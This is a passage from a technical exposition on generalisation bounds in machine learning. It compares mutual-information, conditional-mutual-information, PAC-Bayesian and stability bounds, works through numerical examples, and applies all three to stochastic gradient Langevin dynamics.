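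The argument is valid, but it needs random labels to take much longer to fit than true ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that they took longer only by a small constant factor. Suppose that this factor is $k$, and that a bound proportional to the number of steps, like the one for smooth convex losses, held for the error rate. If the network fits the true labels in $T$ steps, it fits the random labels in $kT$ steps, so the bound at that point must be at least 0.9. After $T$ steps it must therefore be at least $0.9/k$. For the bound to be as low as the measured gap of about 14 points for the true labels, $k$ would have to exceed six. The non-convex bound grows more slowly with $T$, so $k$ would have to be larger. At $\beta c=1$ the bound grows like $\sqrt T$, and $k$ would have to be about 40.

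## Information-theoretic bounds and how they relate to the other two

The mutual information between the training sample and the learner's output measures how much the output depends on the sample. When it is small, the average generalisation gap is also small. Unlike the uniform stability coefficient, mutual information depends on the data distribution as well as on the algorithm. Russo and Zou proved a mutual information bound in 2016 for finite sets of predictors, to control the bias that arises when analysts explore a data set before choosing what to report. Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite classes in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017).

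### Mutual information and the bound

Write $W$ for the learner's output (no longer for a number of weights). Let $Q_S$ be the distribution of $W$ on the sample $S$, which for a deterministic learner puts all its mass on $A(S)$, and let $\bar Q$ be the average of $Q_S$ over samples. Someone who knew the algorithm and the data distribution, but had not seen the sample, would predict the output with $\bar Q$. The mutual information is the average divergence between the two:

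$$I(W;S)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\,\|\,\bar Q).$$

The mutual information between the sample and the output is zero when the two are independent, and at most $\ln K$ if there are $K$ predictors. It is also symmetric, meaning that the sample and the output each provide the same amount of information about the other.

The loss can be unbounded as long as it is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, which means that $\mathbb{E}_z\,e^{t[\ell(w,z)-R(w)]}\le e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$ for every fixed $w$ and every $t$. By Hoeffding's inequality, losses between 0 and $M$ satisfy this with $\sigma=M/2$.

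The proof uses the change of measure from the PAC-Bayesian theorem, with $\bar Q$ in place of the prior:

$$\lambda\,[R(Q_S)-R_S(Q_S)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|\bar Q)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\bar Q}\,e^{\lambda[R(w)-R_S(w)]}.$$

Now average over samples. The divergence becomes $I(W;S)$. Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the logarithm, where each $w$ is fixed and contributes at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n}$. The average gap is therefore at most $I(W;S)/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2n$. No term here is random, so we can use the best $\lambda$ without a grid. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative gaps, and the result is the Xu–Raginsky bound:

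$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,[R(W)-R_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

The information-theoretic bound is much tighter than the vacuous bound that uniform stability gave for the learner that always predicts the more common training label. With 10,000 examples and equally likely labels, this learner outputs each label with probability close to 1/2, so $I(W;S)$ is about $\ln2$ and the bound is 0.59 percentage points. The true average gap is 0.40 points. If 60% of the labels are $+1$, the learner almost never outputs $-1$, so the information, the bound and the average gap are all practically zero.

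To bound the average absolute gap, in which gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel, Xu and Raginsky replace $I(W;S)$ with $I(W;S)+\ln2$. *A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* points out that some extra term of order $1/\sqrt n$ is unavoidable, because even a learner that ignores its data has sampling error.

### The best possible prior

For any prior $P$, split the logarithm in the divergence as $\ln\frac{Q_S}{P}=\ln\frac{Q_S}{\bar Q}+\ln\frac{\bar Q}{P}$. Averaged over the output and the sample, the first part is the mutual information. The second part depends only on the output, which has distribution $\bar Q$ on average. Hence

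$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)=I(W;S)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P).$$

The left-hand side, the average PAC-Bayesian divergence, is smallest at $P=\bar Q$, where it equals $I(W;S)$. The Xu–Raginsky bound is therefore the in-expectation PAC-Bayesian bound with the best possible prior, which *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) calls the oracle prior. This prior is valid because it does not depend on the sample, but computing it requires knowing $D$.

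A worse prior loosens the bound by an amount that is easy to calculate for Gaussian data. Suppose that $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the loss is $\min(1,(w-z)^2)$, and the learner returns the mean of 100 examples plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The mutual information is $\tfrac12\ln2$, or 0.35, and the bound on the average gap is 4.2 points. A statistician who does not know the true mean might choose a standard Gaussian prior. This prior adds 1.59 to the average divergence and raises the bound to 9.8 points.

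Mutual information requires no choice of prior, and a proof can use whatever we know about $D$. But $I(W;S)$ depends on all the samples we might have drawn, so we can't compute it from the observed sample and the posterior, as we can $\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)$. In practice, theorists use properties of the algorithm to bound $I(W;S)$ from above, and by the identity every choice of prior gives such a bound.

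Xu and Raginsky also consider the learner that minimises the average of $R_S(W)$ plus $I(W;S)/\lambda$. This learner depends on the unknown $D$, but replacing the information by its upper bound $\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)$ gives the Gibbs posterior as the solution, so the two theories lead to the same algorithm.

### Deterministic learners with continuous output

If we reduce the noise in the Gaussian example to $10^{-10}$, the information rises to 20.7 and the bound to 32 points. With no noise, both are infinite. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, give a short argument that no choice of prior avoids this. A deterministic learner puts all its mass on one predictor, so the divergence is finite only if the prior gives that predictor positive probability. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many predictors, and an output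 with a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The divergence is therefore infinite for almost every sample, whatever the prior, and so is the mutual information.

A single real number can carry infinitely many bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) point out in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that revealing one data point can therefore make mutual information infinite, even though it does not harm generalisation. There are two main ways to fix this.

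### Information about one example at a time

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, start from the fact that the average gap is the mean over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(W,z')-\mathbb{E}\,\ell(W,z_i)$, where $z'$ is a fresh example. Each term is the gap of a problem with a single training example, so the Xu–Raginsky bound with $n=1$ applies to it:

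$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,[R(W)-R_S(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,I(W;z_i)}.$$

This bound is never worse than the original, because $\sum_iI(W;z_i)\le I(W;S)$ when the examples are independent, and the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average.

For the noiseless sample mean, the other $n-1$ examples act as noise that hides $z_i$. A calculation with Gaussian variances gives $I(W;z_i)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$, about $1/(2n)$. With 100 examples, the bound is 5.0 points, whereas the original bound was infinite. It is still much larger than the true average gap, which is 0.4 points and shrinks like $1/n$, while the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

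Frey and colleagues generalise this to blocks. They divide the sample into $n/m$ blocks $S_j$ of $m$ examples each and compare the output's distribution given one block, $Q_{S_j}$, with a prior. For losses between 0 and $M$, the average gap is at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\sum_j\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_{S_j}\|P)}.$$

A block size of $m=n$ gives the ordinary in-expectation PAC-Bayesian bound, and $m=1$ with the oracle prior gives a bound in terms of single-example information. By the same identity as before, the sum equals $\sum_jI(W;S_j)+\frac nm\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P)$. Smaller blocks reduce the first term but count the penalty for a mistaken prior more times. The table gives the bound in percentage points for the mean of 100 Gaussian examples, first with the oracle prior and then with a prior of the same width whose centre is off by 0.045.

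| Block size $m$ | Oracle prior | Prior off by 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |

With the oracle prior, single examples give the best bound, but a small error in the prior makes large blocks better. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) proves a related result, that bounds based on randomly chosen subsets never decrease as the subset size grows.

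### A table of paired examples

Steinke and Zakynthinou change the question from how much of the sample we could reconstruct to how well we could recognise it. Draw $2n$ examples and arrange them in a table $\tilde Z$ with $n$ rows of two. In each row a fair coin $U_i$ decides which example goes into the training sample. The other example exists only in the analysis. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the output reveals about the coin tosses to someone who can see the table:

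$$\mathrm{CMI}=I(W;U\,|\,\tilde Z)\le n\ln2.$$

The upper limit holds because $n$ coin tosses contain only $n$ bits. A learner that returns only its first training example has a CMI of one bit, although its mutual information may be infinite.

To get a bound, compare the losses on the unused and the used examples. Their average difference has the same expectation as the generalisation gap. For a predictor that does not depend on the coins, the difference in each row is a number of size at most $M$ with a random sign, so the change of measure gives

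$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,[R(W)-R_S(W)]\big|\le M\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

A sharper bound holds for a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training sample. If it misclassifies an example in the table, it cannot have trained on that example, so the mistake reveals that row's coin toss, which is one bit of information. The expected error rate is therefore at most $\mathrm{CMI}/(n\ln2)$. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a version for all losses between 0 and 1, with 1.5 in place of $1/\ln2\approx1.44$.

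In a simple example, points on a line are labelled $+1$ to the right of an unknown threshold and $-1$ to the left. The learner puts its cut at the leftmost training point labelled $+1$. Someone who knows the table can find the cut by checking its positive points from left to right. The first is in the training sample with probability one half, and if it is, the cut is there. If it isn't, they check the next point, and so on. This takes two yes-or-no checks on average, so the CMI is at most two bits, and with 100 examples the average error rate is at most 2%. The true average is about 1%.

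The sample mean behaves in the opposite way. If the data are continuous, the $2^n$ training samples that can be drawn from a table all have different means, so the mean identifies every coin toss. Its CMI is therefore $n\ln2$, the maximum, and the bound is vacuous. The table below compares the bounds on the average gap for both learners with 100 examples, in percentage points.

| Bound | Mean of Gaussian data | Leftmost positive point |
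|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Uniform stability | 100 | 100 |
| Mutual information, or PAC-Bayes with any fixed prior | infinite | infinite |
| Single-example information | 5.0 | infinite |
| CMI | 118 | 2.0 |
| Information about one coin toss, given only its row | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Single-example information is infinite for the threshold learner because the cut sometimes falls exactly on a given training point, an event that has probability zero under $\bar Q$. Uniform stability fails for both learners, because one extreme example can move the mean arbitrarily far and one example can change the threshold learner's prediction at some point. The last row combines both repairs and is useful in both columns. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) also combines CMI with single-example information and applies the result to noisy iterative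 algorithms.

The argument that each mistake adds one bit to the CMI also applies to the random-label experiment. The Inception network fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. If its test errors are typical, its CMI is at least 7,100 bits with true labels and at least 45,000 of the 50,000 possible bits with random ones. A CMI bound can therefore differ between the two cases. But a network's weights may identify the training images in the same way that a mean identifies its sample, which would make the CMI maximal even for true labels. Later variants therefore count only the information in quantities derived from the output. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) lists versions based on predictions, losses and differences between losses.

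### How information relates to stability

Bu and colleagues took their idea from stability. Single-example information, $I(W;z_i)$, is the average divergence between the output's distribution given $z_i$ and its overall distribution. Like $\gamma$, it measures sensitivity to one example, but it averages over examples, whereas $\gamma$ takes the worst case, and it depends on $D$. The conditional information $I(W;z_i\,|\,\text{the other examples})$ is closer to stability because it holds the rest of the sample fixed. It is never smaller than $I(W;z_i)$, and for the noiseless mean it is infinite, because we can subtract the other examples and recover $z_i$ exactly.

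Uniform stability and low mutual information do not imply each other. The learner that outputs the mean of numbers between 0 and 1 has uniform stability $\gamma\le1/n$ under the loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, but for continuous data its mutual information is infinite and its conditional mutual information (CMI) is maximal. The learner that predicts the more common label has $\gamma=1$ but at most one bit of mutual information. The threshold learner generalises even though it has neither a small $\gamma$ nor finite mutual information.

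The main reason is that uniform stability concerns only the loss, while information depends on every digit of the output, including digits that do not affect any prediction. An advantage of information bounds is that one bound covers every bounded loss, whereas a stability bound for the hinge loss does not directly apply to other losses. Another is that further processing of the output cannot increase the information.

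To connect stability with information, Steinke and Zakynthinou consider only the information in the table of losses and add Gaussian noise to each loss. Stability then limits this information, which gives a bound of order $\gamma+1/n$ on the mean square of the generalisation gap. A direct stability argument gives a stronger bound, of order $\gamma^2+1/n$. For the best-tuned regularised learner, with $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the bound on the typical gap is therefore of order $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

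### Differential privacy gives both

A condition on the distribution of the output, not just on the loss, can control stability and information together. A randomised learner is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. As with private predictions, this gives $\gamma\le M(e^\varepsilon-1)$ for losses between 0 and $M$. Steinke and Zakynthinou quote the limit

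$$I(W;S)\le\tfrac12\varepsilon^2n,$$

and prove the same limit for CMI. The Xu–Raginsky bound on the average gap is then $M\varepsilon/2$. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 0.5 points, compared with 1.0 from the limit on $\gamma$. Stability also provides high-probability bounds for the expected loss. On the PAC-Bayesian side, the average divergence from the oracle prior is at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2n$, and privacy even allows a prior to depend on the training data.

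The learner that predicts the more common label becomes private if we randomise its prediction when the label counts are close. Let $j$ be the number of $+1$ labels minus $n/2$, and predict $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon j})$. Replacing one example changes $j$ by at most 1, so the odds change by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. With 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 60% positive labels, the learner predicts $-1$ about once in 20,000 runs. The error rate rises by about 0.001 percentage points, while $\gamma$ falls from 1 to about 0.0025. The earlier remedy, predicting each label with a probability equal to its share, raised the error rate by eight percentage points.

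A weaker condition bounds the change in the probability of any set of outputs by an additive $\varepsilon$ rather than a multiplicative factor. This bounds CMI by $\varepsilon n$ and $\gamma$ by $M\varepsilon$, but it does not bound the mutual information. For example, a learner that outputs one training example chosen at random satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon=1/n$, so its CMI is at most 1, but its mutual information is infinite if the data are continuous.

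### Rare samples on which the learner fails

A bound on the average generalisation gap gives little information about rare failures. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a learner that usually returns a fixed predictor but, with probability $p$, memorises its whole sample. Its CMI is about $pn$, which can be small compared with $n$, yet any bound that holds for more than a fraction $1-p$ of runs must allow for total overfitting. Xu and Raginsky prove a bound that holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases, but it replaces $I(W;S)$ by a multiple of $I(W;S)/\delta+\ln(2/\delta)$. PAC-Bayesian and stability bounds depend on $\delta$ only through $\ln(1/\delta)$.

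Frey and colleagues prove that block bounds have a strong form of the same weakness. In their example, the data are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to about $3n\ln n$. The learner almost always returns a predictor with zero loss everywhere, but if the first block falls in a certain set, which has probability $1/(n\ln n)$, it instead returns a predictor with zero loss on the remaining training examples and a loss of 1 on all other numbers.

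The block bound on the average gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$ whenever the blocks are a vanishing fraction of the sample. With 10,000 examples and blocks of size one, however, one sample in 92,000 has a gap of at least 96 points. The usual penalty, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, would be 2.4 points at $\delta = 1/92{,}000$. A high-probability version of the bound with a penalty proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$ cannot shrink faster than about $1/\ln n$.

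Replacing the average divergences with those of the blocks actually drawn does not help. On the bad samples their sum is only of order $\ln n$, because no single block reveals what the learner has memorised. The ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound avoids this problem by using the divergence for the whole sample, which is at least of order $n$ on those samples under the prior in the proof. For measures of the gap that are never negative, Markov's inequality still gives a bound in $1/\delta$.

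Other measures of dependence are more sensitive to rare events. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives bounds for many of them from one principle. Let $p$ be the probability that the absolute gap exceeds $s$, and let $q$ be the same probability if the output came from an independent sample. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives $q\le2e^{-2ns^2}$. Recording only whether the gap exceeds $s$ cannot increase a divergence, so $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\le I(W;S)$ for mutual information. The $\chi^2$-divergence, which averages the squared density ratio, gives $p\le q+\sqrt{q(1-q)\chi^2}$.

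The table gives these inequalities' limits on the gap, in percentage points, for the learner that predicts the more common label, with 10,000 examples and equally likely labels. It also includes an older bound based on maximal leakage, which for a finite class is $\ln\sum_w\max_SQ_S(w)$.

| Measure | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (Xu–Raginsky) | 5.9 | vacuous |
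| Mutual information, from $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)$ | 3.0 | vacuous |
| $\chi^2$-divergence | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Maximal leakage | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The stronger measures restore the logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$, but they can be much larger than the mutual information. In this example, maximal leakage remains $\ln2$ even when 60% of the labels are $+1$ and the mutual information is almost zero. Liu and colleagues recover the best known inequalities for mutual information and $\chi^2$, and improve on those for several other divergences. They also derive a new bound for approximate differential privacy, which allows the limit set by the factor $e^\varepsilon$ to be exceeded by a small additive probability and had been harder to analyse than the exact kind.

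The choice of dependence measure also matters for heavy-tailed losses, which are not sub-Gaussian. Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, use a family of measures that runs from total variation to more extreme averages of the density ratio. Some of these measures give finite bounds on the average gap even if the loss has infinite variance. If only moments up to order 1.5 exist and the dependence measure stays bounded, the bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

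## One algorithm analysed three ways

Deterministic training with continuous output makes the KL divergence infinite, and the stability bound for SGD on a non-convex loss can grow exponentially with the total step size. Adding Gaussian noise to every update removes both problems, so we can apply stability, PAC-Bayesian bounds and mutual information to one algorithm and compare the results. That algorithm is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

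$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t g_t+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta_t}{\kappa}}\;\xi_t.$$

Here $g_t=\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{i_t})$ is the gradient on a randomly chosen training example, and $\xi_t$ contains an independent standard Gaussian for each weight. A larger inverse temperature $\kappa$ means less noise, and SGD is the limit of infinite $\kappa$. Welling and Teh introduced SGLD in 2011 to sample from Bayesian posteriors. With tiny steps, a suitable penalty on the weights and enough time, the distribution of its output approaches the Gibbs posterior with $\lambda=\kappa$.

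### What the noise does

On a non-convex loss, a run of SGD may pass close to a ridge between two valleys. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, call this "fence-sitting". Replacing one training example moves the ridge slightly, so two runs that were almost identical can descend into different valleys.

With noise, the choice of valley is random for both samples. If the noise near the ridge has standard deviation $s$ and the replacement moves the ridge by $s/100$, the probability of entering the left valley changes by at most 0.4 percentage points. Two particular runs may still end far apart, but $\gamma$ measures the difference between expected losses, so only the two distributions need to be close.

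The noise also keeps divergences finite. Suppose that two noisy processes are at the same weights, and that one moves along the gradient $g$ and the other along $g'$. Their means then differ by $\eta\|g-g'\|$ and the variance is $2\eta/\kappa$, so by the KL formula for Gaussians this step contributes

$$\frac{\kappa\eta}{4}\,\|g-g'\|^2$$

to the divergence. By the chain rule, the divergence between two whole paths is the sum of these contributions, averaged over the weights that the first process visits. The divergence between the final weights is at most as large. The three analyses add up costs of this kind, but they compare the training run with different processes.

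### Stability: comparison with a neighbouring sample

Suppose first that every step uses the full training sample. At the same weights, the gradients for two neighbouring samples differ by at most $2L/n$, because the $n-1$ shared examples cancel. The total divergence is therefore at most $\kappa L^2\sum_t\eta_t/n^2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the expectation of a loss between 0 and $M$ changes by at most $M$ times the square root of half the divergence, so

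$$\gamma\le\frac{ML}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{t}\eta_t}.$$

The smoothness constant $\beta$ does not appear, because a divergence, unlike the distance between two runs, cannot grow when both distributions go through the same map. This short proof uses a method from *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (Li, Luo and Qiao, 2019). Mou and colleagues had obtained a bound of the same order with a differential equation for the density of the weights and a different measure, the squared Hellinger distance.

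Steps on single examples are harder to analyse. With probability $1/n$ the two runs draw the changed example, and their gradients may then differ by $2L$. Averaging the effect of this difference over the draw gives a bound of order $L\sqrt{\kappa\sum\eta_t/n}$. For 50,000 examples, this is about 220 times larger than the full-batch bound. The average treats the drawn example as known. If the noise is wide enough to hide which example was drawn, however, the swap changes the density of the next weights by only a fraction of order $1/n$, and the squared distance by order $1/n^2$.

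Mou and colleagues use this to recover the full-batch rate for steps of at most $\ln2/(\kappa L^2)$. If only the first $k_0$ steps are longer, then for losses between 0 and 1 the average gap is at most

$$\frac{2k_0}{n}+\frac{L}{n}\sqrt{\kappa\sum_{t>k_0}\eta_t}.$$

In this theorem, $L$ is an upper bound on the difference between two examples' gradients at the same weights. That difference is at most twice the Lipschitz constant. Long steps increase the bound considerably; with 50,000 examples, a thousand of them add 0.04.

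### PAC-Bayes: comparison with no data at all

For the PAC-Bayesian bound, the comparison process starts from the same Gaussian distribution and receives the same noise, but takes no gradient steps. Its weights stay Gaussian and never depend on the sample, so their distribution is a valid prior. Each step now costs $\kappa\eta_t\|g_t\|^2/4$, and McAllester's bound gives a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_t\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2}$$

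with high probability over samples.

In the stability proof, the shared examples cancel inside the gradient difference, which gives the factor $1/n$. But $\gamma$ must hold for every pair of samples, so the proof must use the worst-case constant $L$. Nothing cancels in the PAC-Bayesian proof, and $n$ enters only through the square root in McAllester's bound. However, the sum contains the actual gradients from training on the observed sample.

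Mou and colleagues also discount early steps. Adding up the cost of the whole path ignores that later noise blurs the effect of earlier gradients. They instead follow the divergence of the current weights from the prior. With a penalty $\tfrac\mu2\|w\|^2$ and a narrow enough starting distribution, each gradient step raises this divergence, while the noise and the penalty shrink it at a rate proportional to its size. The divergence after $T$ steps is then at most

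$$\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,e^{-\frac\mu2(\eta_{t+1}+\dots+\eta_T)}\,\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2.$$

If the steps add up to 1, the first gradient keeps 99.5% of its weight at $\mu=0.01$ but only 0.7% at $\mu=10$.

### Mutual information: comparison with the average sample

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, apply the chain rule to mutual information. The information in the path is at most the sum, over steps, of what the next weights reveal about the drawn example to someone who knows the current weights. Each step is like a noisy communication channel that carries a signal of length at most $\eta_tL$. For SGLD it reveals at most $\kappa\eta_tL^2/4$, so by the Xu–Raginsky bound

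$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W)-R_S(W)]\big|\le ML\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{8n}\sum_t\eta_t}.$$

This bound has the disadvantages of both others: it contains the worst-case $L$, shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, and limits only the average gap. Pensia and colleagues acknowledge that Mou and colleagues' stability bound is tighter for the final weights, but their own bound also covers any output computed from the path, such as the average of the weights. It also allows some examples to be drawn more often than others, as long as the choice does not depend on the current weights. Momentum raises the bound by only a factor of $\sqrt2$ if the algorithm also adds noise to the running sum of gradients.

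Negrea and colleagues (2019) later reduced the loss by using priors that depend on a random part of the training sample. A comparison process with access to all but one example can approximate the full gradient to within order $L/n$. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* gives the resulting bound as $\frac{L}{2(n-1)}\sqrt{\kappa\sum\eta_t}$, which is of the same order as the stability bound.

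The same paper identifies a weakness of the chain rule. If the comparison process depends only on the current weights, the missing example adds a penalty at every step, and the total can grow without limit. Yet in the table of paired examples, which member of a pair the learner used is only one bit of information. The paper's own comparison process uses the whole path so far to estimate which member was used, so the penalty can fall as the estimate improves.

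### The three bounds in numbers

The table uses $n=50{,}000$, $\kappa=10{,}000$ and two million steps of size $5\times10^{-7}$, for a total step size of 1. $L=10$ bounds both the gradients and the differences between them. The table sets all constants to one and ignores the discount for early steps.

| Mean squared gradient during training | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (average gap) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
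| PAC-Bayes (high probability) | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.37 |
| Mutual information (average gap) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The PAC-Bayesian expression is smaller than the stability bound when the typical gradient is shorter than $L/\sqrt n$, which is 0.045 here. The mutual information bound is vacuous in every column for losses between 0 and 1, and using its true constant, $1/\sqrt8$, lowers it only to 1.6.

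The first two columns make PAC-Bayes look better than it is, because they describe runs that hardly train. With small steps, the gradient updates lower the empirical risk by at most about $\sum\eta_t\|g_t\|^2$, which is 0.0001 in the first column and 0.01 in the second. A two-class network usually starts with a logistic loss near $\ln2\approx0.69$. Reducing that loss to near zero with step sizes that sum to 1 requires a mean squared gradient norm of about 0.7.

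However, the stability row bounds only the average gap. At $\delta=0.05$, the mean-square argument for stable learners gives a high-probability bound of 0.22 for $\gamma=0.02$. The table omits the $\delta$ terms in the PAC-Bayesian theorem, which raise the three PAC-Bayesian values to 0.021, 0.049 and 0.37. The PAC-Bayesian high-probability bound is therefore tighter than the stability bound in the first two columns but looser in the third.

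### Small gradients and the faster rate together

Li and colleagues combined the factor $1/n$ with the gradients that training meets. Let $Q_z$ be the distribution of the output when one training example is $z$ and the others are random. For losses between 0 and $M$, they show that the average gap is at most $2M\,\mathbb{E}_z\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_z\|P)}$ for any prior $P$ that does not depend on the sample. They choose as $P$ the distribution that results when a blank example with zero gradient takes the place of $z$. In full-batch training, the two processes then differ at each step by only $\nabla\ell(w_t,z)/n$. Adding up the costs gives an average gap of order

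$$\frac Mn\sqrt{\kappa\sum_t\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2},$$

where $\|g_t\|^2$ now stands for the squared gradient averaged over the training examples.

With constants set to one, this is 0.0017 in the last column of the table, less than a tenth of the stability bound. The theorem for single-example steps has a constant of about 4 in this notation, but it requires steps of at most $1/(100\kappa L^2)$, or a hundred-millionth here. At that size, reaching a total step size of 1 would take 2,000 passes through the data. Steps can be up to a hundred times longer if the constant rises to 42, which makes the bound 0.07. The prior depends on the unknown distribution $D$, and the bound limits only the average gap. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Li and colleagues return to uniform stability and the worst-case $L$.

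Unlike $\gamma$, the sum of squared gradients can differ between true and random labels. Li and colleagues trained a network with noisy full-batch gradients on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, replacing varying shares of the labels with random ones. More random labels led to larger gradients, a larger gap and a larger bound. The curves for the bound and the gap had similar shapes, but the bound was well above the gap. The bound was non-vacuous on all 60,000 images with true labels, in a run they stopped at 90% training accuracy because training was slow.

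### Bounds that stop growing with time

Apart from the discount for early steps, all these bounds grow as long as training continues. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, use the noise to limit this growth. They assume a smooth, Lipschitz loss with weight decay, and measure the distance between two distributions of weights by how far probability must move to turn one into the other. An idealised SGLD step on shared examples shrinks a version of this distance by a fixed factor, even if the loss is not convex. A step on the changed example adds at most a multiple of $\eta L$. The two effects balance, and for small batches the bound levels off at order $1/n$.

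However, the constants are enormous. One of them, $\exp[2\kappa L^2(\beta-\mu)/\mu^2]$, equals $e^{4{,}000{,}000}$ when $\kappa=10{,}000$, $L=10$, $\beta=1$ and $\mu=0.5$. It disappears if $\mu\ge\beta$, but then the penalty is strong enough to make the training objective convex. The bound for actual SGLD with $d$ weights has a further term of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$, so keeping the rate $1/n$ requires step sizes of order $1/(n^2d)$. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that is about $4\times10^{-16}$.

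Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, avoid these constants for Langevin dynamics in continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. Start the weights from a Gaussian prior $P$ and choose the penalty so that the process has the Gibbs posterior $Q_\kappa$ as its stationary distribution. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the weights at time $t$. By a general form of the second law of thermodynamics, $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|Q_\kappa)$ never increases, so it is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_\kappa)$. Hence

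$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|P)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_\kappa)+\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_t}\ln\frac{Q_\kappa(w)}{P(w)}=\kappa\,\big[R_S(P)-R_S(p_t)\big],$$

because the normalising constant of the Gibbs posterior cancels. The divergence from the prior is at most $\kappa$ times the fall in training loss. A sum of squared gradients keeps growing even after the loss has stopped falling, because the noise keeps pushing the weights uphill and the gradient keeps pulling them back.

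The resulting high-probability bound on the gap at any time is $\sqrt{[\kappa R_S(P)+\ln(1/\delta)]/2n}$, which does not depend on gradients or the number of weights. For an initial loss of 0.69 and the values of $\kappa$ and $n$ in the table, the bound is 0.26, and it is the same for random labels if the initial loss is the same. At this noise level, the average training error on random two-class labels therefore stays at about 24% or more, so the process cannot fit them. Harel and colleagues trained networks with enough noise to get non-vacuous bounds on several small two-class problems, but the bounds were not very tight. The proof also covers finite steps if we know their stationary distribution, which is usually hard to find.

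### When the noise is too weak to prevent memorisation

If $\kappa$ is much larger than $n$, SGLD can fit random labels, and the bound of Harel and colleagues is vacuous. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, study this case for the Gibbs posterior. Its divergence from the prior has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_\kappa\|P)=\int_0^\kappa\big[R_S(Q_\tau)-R_S(Q_\kappa)\big]\,d\tau.$$

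This is the area between the curve of training loss against inverse temperature and the curve's final height. The bound of Harel and colleagues replaces this area with a rectangle as high as the initial loss. If the loss falls quickly while there is still a lot of noise, the area is much smaller than the rectangle. True and random labels can therefore give nearly the same training loss at $\kappa$ but very different bounds.

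Maurer and colleagues tested this with SGLD on 8,000 examples from two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\kappa$ up to 64,000. On MNIST with true labels, the training error fell from 50% to 17% by $\kappa=500$. With random labels, it fell much more slowly but reached about 10% or less at the highest $\kappa$. At that $\kappa$, the computed bound was above 50% for random labels, as it must be, and close to the test error for true labels.

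These values are not proven guarantees, because nobody has shown that SGLD with practical step sizes comes close enough to the Gibbs posterior. Even with favourable guesses for the unknown constants, the theory would need step sizes of order $10^{-7}$. Maurer and colleagues instead rescale the area by the factor that makes the bound for random labels equal to 50%, the known error rate for such labels, and assume the same factor applies to true labels. They justify this assumption only for a simplified regression problem.

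### What is left open for SGD

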